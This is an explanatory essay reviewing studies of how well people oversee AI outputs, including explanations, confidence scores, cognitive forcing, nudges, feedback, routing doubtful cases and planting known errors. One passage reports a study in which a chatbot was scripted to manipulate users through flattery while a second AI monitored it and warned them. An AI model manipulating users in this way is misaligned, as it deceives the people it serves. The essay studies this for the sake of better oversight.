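Designers add explanations so that reviewers can check the AI's reasoning rather than guess whether to trust its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from scans and a short history. One group had no AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

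The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice the model's errors.

The study's figures give limited support to that conclusion. Radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25–31% of those that came with little or none. Some of the improvement may be due to better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step and 75% when not. The advantage held after a statistical adjustment for this, but not when the comparison was limited to cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format.

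The lists of five did worse, although doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early. Radiologists accepted 63–80% of the wrong diagnoses that came first in a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities because a list of five looks complete. The best format improved radiologists' accuracy, but GPT-4 by itself was still more accurate than any of the groups.

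Recognising a bad recommendation may also not be enough to improve people's decisions. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an online experiment that Walter ran with Biermann and Horton. A simple explanation helped more participants see that an algorithm was biased, but their decisions didn't improve on average. They apparently knew the advice was wrong but didn't know what to do instead.

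A more promising approach is to show reviewers the AI's evidence and withhold its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this output. The main comparison covered the 280 sentences with the lowest fact-checker confidence.

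Workers who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those working alone. They did better when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79% against 71%) and no worse when it was wrong (64% against 61.5%). Workers who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they did worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve.

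*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) reports a similar result for discrimination. In its experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When it only flagged descriptive information, their decisions were as unbiased as without AI.

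If the AI is much better than the reviewer, withholding its verdict deprives the reviewer of its most useful output. Jain and colleagues tested the idea on sentences where their AI was less accurate than people.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is meant to help reviewers decide which outputs to check most carefully. This works only if the score is calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the outputs marked "70% confident" are correct.

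Even a calibrated confidence score may not help. The fact-checker's scores were fairly well calibrated, and the screen labelled low ones as low. Workers who saw its verdict with a score still did worse than unaided workers on the sentences it got wrong. Those who saw the verdict alone did not do significantly worse, although this doesn't prove that the score caused the harm. The clinicians reading knee scans also followed wrong advice most often when the AI's displayed confidence was lowest.

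In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed a percentage whenever a simulated AI was unsure, and found no significant difference from showing an explanation alone. Both this experiment and the fact-checking one used online workers, and there is still no good test among professionals in their own jobs.

### Training

Training might teach reviewers what kinds of mistakes an AI makes, or keep them in practice at the task itself. Neither has been well tested as a way to make professionals better at reviewing AI. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had no untrained group for comparison. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, says that evaluation of automation bias at that stage of training remains limited.

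Mitchell and colleagues recommend exercises to maintain expertise in the task, enforced breaks, and rotation between doing the same work with and without assistance. These proposals are sensible because they address fatigue and lost practice separately, but the paper doesn't test them.

Indirect evidence suggests that practice helps. When Jain and colleagues returned to their pool of fact-checkers, average unaided accuracy had risen from 75% to 83%. The researchers attribute this to experience, though less able workers may also have dropped out. A better test would randomly assign reviewers to training or no training, then measure several months later how often they rejected wrong outputs and how often they rejected right ones.

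### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing makes reviewers think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested it on 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, and a quarter of the suggestions were wrong.

Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others, in the three forcing designs, had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or choose an ingredient first and then decide whether to change their answer. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient. The last row is estimated from the other two.

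| Questions | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But people also seem to have rejected more correct suggestions, and because these were three times as common, overall accuracy hardly changed. Forcing would therefore be more valuable where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a correct one. In cases where the AI was wrong, people did far worse even with forcing than people who had no AI.

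A newer trial found no such benefit. It appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026, and the details here come from *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026). Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last block, where the researchers had also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, physicians who judged each case before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

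The physicians rejected at least some of the AI's answers in the last block, where accepting every answer would have scored zero. But only six of the 48 volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Reviewers can reject many bad outputs individually without realising that the system has broken down.

Chance may explain part of the difference between the two trials. The overall score of 58% in the last block suggests that the two groups of physicians were about equal in size, with roughly 24 in each. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the 13-point gap would be about 1 to 25 points. Neely gives no interval, so it would be rash to conclude that forcing made the physicians worse.

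The trials also tested different interventions. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the results of three forcing designs, only one of which made people answer before seeing the AI's answer. Their main result is therefore not specific evidence for answering first, though they found no significant difference between the three designs.

Another explanation is that judging first helps only if the first judgement is fairly good. On the questions where the simulated AI was wrong, people without AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, so those who saw its suggestion could regain a lot of accuracy by relying on their own judgement. In the heart-sound trial, the mismatched cues may have made the physicians' own first judgements worse. A physician who made a mistake and then saw the AI make the same one would have felt more confident in the wrong answer.

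Delayed advice can also be less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped physicians more when they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis. This would explain why forcing lowers accuracy somewhat when the AI is right, but not the result in the last block of the heart-sound trial, where all the advice was wrong and physicians should have benefited from ignoring it.

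Other results are mixed too. Judging first helped in the earlier experiments on defendants' guilt, which Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran for *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing did not reduce a biased AI's influence on decisions about mental health emergencies. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias. An employer considering forcing should first find out how accurate its reviewers are without AI.

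Reviewers may also dislike designs that demand more effort. Buçinca's participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy hard thinking and people who don't both improved at spotting which ingredient to remove, but those who enjoy it benefited more on the full task, which also required choosing a replacement. One researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate the extra effort better than ordinary consumers. They may, but a physician with patients waiting also has more reason to resent a 30-second delay.

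### Warnings and nudges

Warning reviewers about a particular output could be more useful than a general warning to be careful, which means doubting every output, if the method used to trigger the specific warning can distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

*AI Watchdog* tested such warnings on 150 people who planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to manipulate them, for example through flattery. A second AI monitored the conversation and displayed a warning when it detected manipulation. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the warnings and 53.7% with them.

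When participants also had to reply to each warning in writing, the researchers could detect no benefit over having no warnings. Briefing people beforehand didn't clearly reduce compliance either. Each group had only 30 people, so moderate effects could have gone unnoticed. Also, nobody had to take the trip or give the presentation. The study measured compliance with manipulative advice, so it can't show whether the warnings would also put people off good advice.

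The best test of a nudge among professionals is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026. They randomly assigned 72 physicians in Pakistan, all with at least ten hours of training in using language models, to two groups. Both groups assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three cases.

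One group also received a nudge with two parts. The first was information about how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, so that physicians would start with realistic expectations. The second was a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on the average assessment of three language models from different families. Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

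This result is encouraging because the physicians were already trained and the nudge left the decision to them. The gain is about half of the 14-point gap between wrong and error-free advice in the team's earlier trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different comparisons. If the whole gain came from the three altered cases, it was about 15 points on those cases. But the confidence interval is wide and includes effects too small to matter much.

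Every physician in the treatment group received both parts of the nudge, so the trial can't show which one worked. The benchmark figure requires almost no resources to display, whereas the traffic light requires three more models to assess every case. The traffic light also supplied new information, so physicians may have done better because other AIs had checked the answer, rather than because the physicians examined it more carefully themselves.

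Three other models may easily detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's advice, but they may miss one that ChatGPT makes by itself if all four were trained on similar data and make the same mistake. The traffic light would then be green for a wrong answer, and physicians might trust that answer more than they would have without the nudge. A trial using the models' natural errors could test this.

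### Outcome feedback

Feedback should help reviewers learn when an AI is reliable and when their own overrides are mistaken. The re-analysis by Berger and colleagues linked feedback to better results, but the studies it covered hadn't varied feedback directly. Walter reports that the experiment with Biermann and Horton did vary it, and that participants who learned how their past decisions had turned out made better decisions and were better at recognising bias.

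Repeated use without feedback may not be enough to teach people to disregard poor recommendations. In The Parliament Magazine, Walter describes another experiment in which people did not learn to do so, even after an explanation and several rounds of use. Feedback can also mislead people, as it did the physicians who tested an invented drug.

Walter thinks feedback is most promising where the algorithm, task, data and reviewer all stay the same. Companies now update their models so often that a reviewer may learn one version's weaknesses just before another replaces it. There is still no good trial of feedback among professionals who check AI at work.

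### Routing doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues also tested the earlier proposal to have people review only the doubtful cases. Their AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. The majority verdict of five or six workers per sentence was correct for 80.6%. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They then replaced the AI's verdict with the workers' on the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower.

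People decided only 15% of the sentences. On those, they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so using their verdicts added about 30 correct ones and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. In another round, workers saw the AI's quotations but not its verdict, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Few experiments achieve synergy on a task where the AI is better than people on average.

The researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences. Few employers will pay five people to check each doubtful output. But single workers were also more accurate than the AI on the doubtful sentences, so one reviewer for each would probably have helped a little.

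The AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and more than half of those errors (about 125) never reached a person because the AI was confident about them. An organisation that uses this method needs some other check for serious errors that the AI makes confidently.

The best arrangement can also change over time. Seeing the AI's quotations no longer helped the more practised workers, and seeing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence score made them less accurate than when they worked alone. A company that tested its review screen on new staff might therefore get a different result if it repeated the test a year later.

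In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model was right on only 46 of 122 items where it had low confidence. Showing people the model's top answers helped on those 46 but not on the other 76, where people adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not. Giving people smaller parts of the task, without the model's answers, didn't produce this pattern. If a hospital sends a scan to a radiologist because its AI is unsure, the hospital should probably withhold the AI's guess, at least until the radiologist has read the scan.

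### Planting known errors

An employer can slip outputs it knows to be wrong into its reviewers' normal work and count how many they catch. Neely recommends this to any executive who relies on human oversight, along with setting thresholds at which the machine must defer. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands used the same method, with one planted command per person.

Suppose a bank plants 50 wrong credit decisions among a reviewer's cases over two months, and the reviewer catches 30. The detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 73%. The bank can conclude that the reviewer misses many errors, but not that this reviewer is better than a colleague who caught 26. To narrow the interval to about four points on either side, the bank would need around 500 planted errors, which is more practical for a team than for one person.

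The bank also has to count false overrides, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50. Suppose it includes 500 decisions it knows are right, and the reviewer overrides 20 (4%). The reviewer is then 15 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. By the earlier formula, this is enough to improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time, which requires a ratio above nine, but not on one that is right 95% of the time, which requires a ratio above 19.

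These results apply to real errors only if the planted ones resemble them. A reviewer may easily catch a loan refused to someone with a spotless record, but miss a refusal based on a plausible misreading of a payslip. The best source of planted errors is probably the AI's own past mistakes, although these exclude any that nobody discovered. The bank must also reverse every planted decision before it affects a customer.

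Reviewers who meet a planted error every day may stay more alert than they would with a system that fails once a month. That is good for customers, but the measured detection rate would then overstate how well reviewers detect errors in periods without planting. An employer could plant errors permanently to keep reviewers alert. Planting also lets reviewers learn from their mistakes when the real outcome never becomes known, such as after a loan is refused. Neely doesn't cite a trial showing that planting errors improves detection.

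### Testing oversight before relying on it

While the AI Act was still a draft, Walter proposed making such tests a legal requirement for every high-risk use. They would check whether people can judge the quality of the AI's advice and overrule it when necessary. The simplest version would compare the results under human oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. He wanted the tests to be part of the conformity assessment, which a high-risk system must pass before sale, and to examine whether feedback improves the results.

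Under Walter's proposal, the law would not let anyone rely on human oversight that failed to prevent harm or made it worse. His policy brief calls for a mechanism to limit or prohibit human oversight in such cases. But his article in The Parliament Magazine, which asks for randomised trials, says that a system with biases people can't correct should not go into use in its current form. The second rule is safer, because the first could leave a biased system running with nobody checking it.

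The Act as passed doesn't require such a trial. Ben Green's proposal for institutional oversight also includes testing human review in advance, but only for government agencies, whereas Walter's would cover private companies too.

Providers usually carry out or arrange the conformity assessment, but deployers decide how reviewers work. A provider might show that recruiters catch 70% of errors when they have five minutes for each application. That would be weak evidence of how many they catch at an employer that allows them 30 seconds. The provider's test could establish whether effective review is possible. To find out whether its own reviewers are effective, each deployer would need to plant errors in the cases they check, and do so again after a major update.

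A reviewer who fails Walter's test may still be useful for hearing appeals, so a rule prohibiting ineffective oversight would need to exempt appeals work or test it separately.
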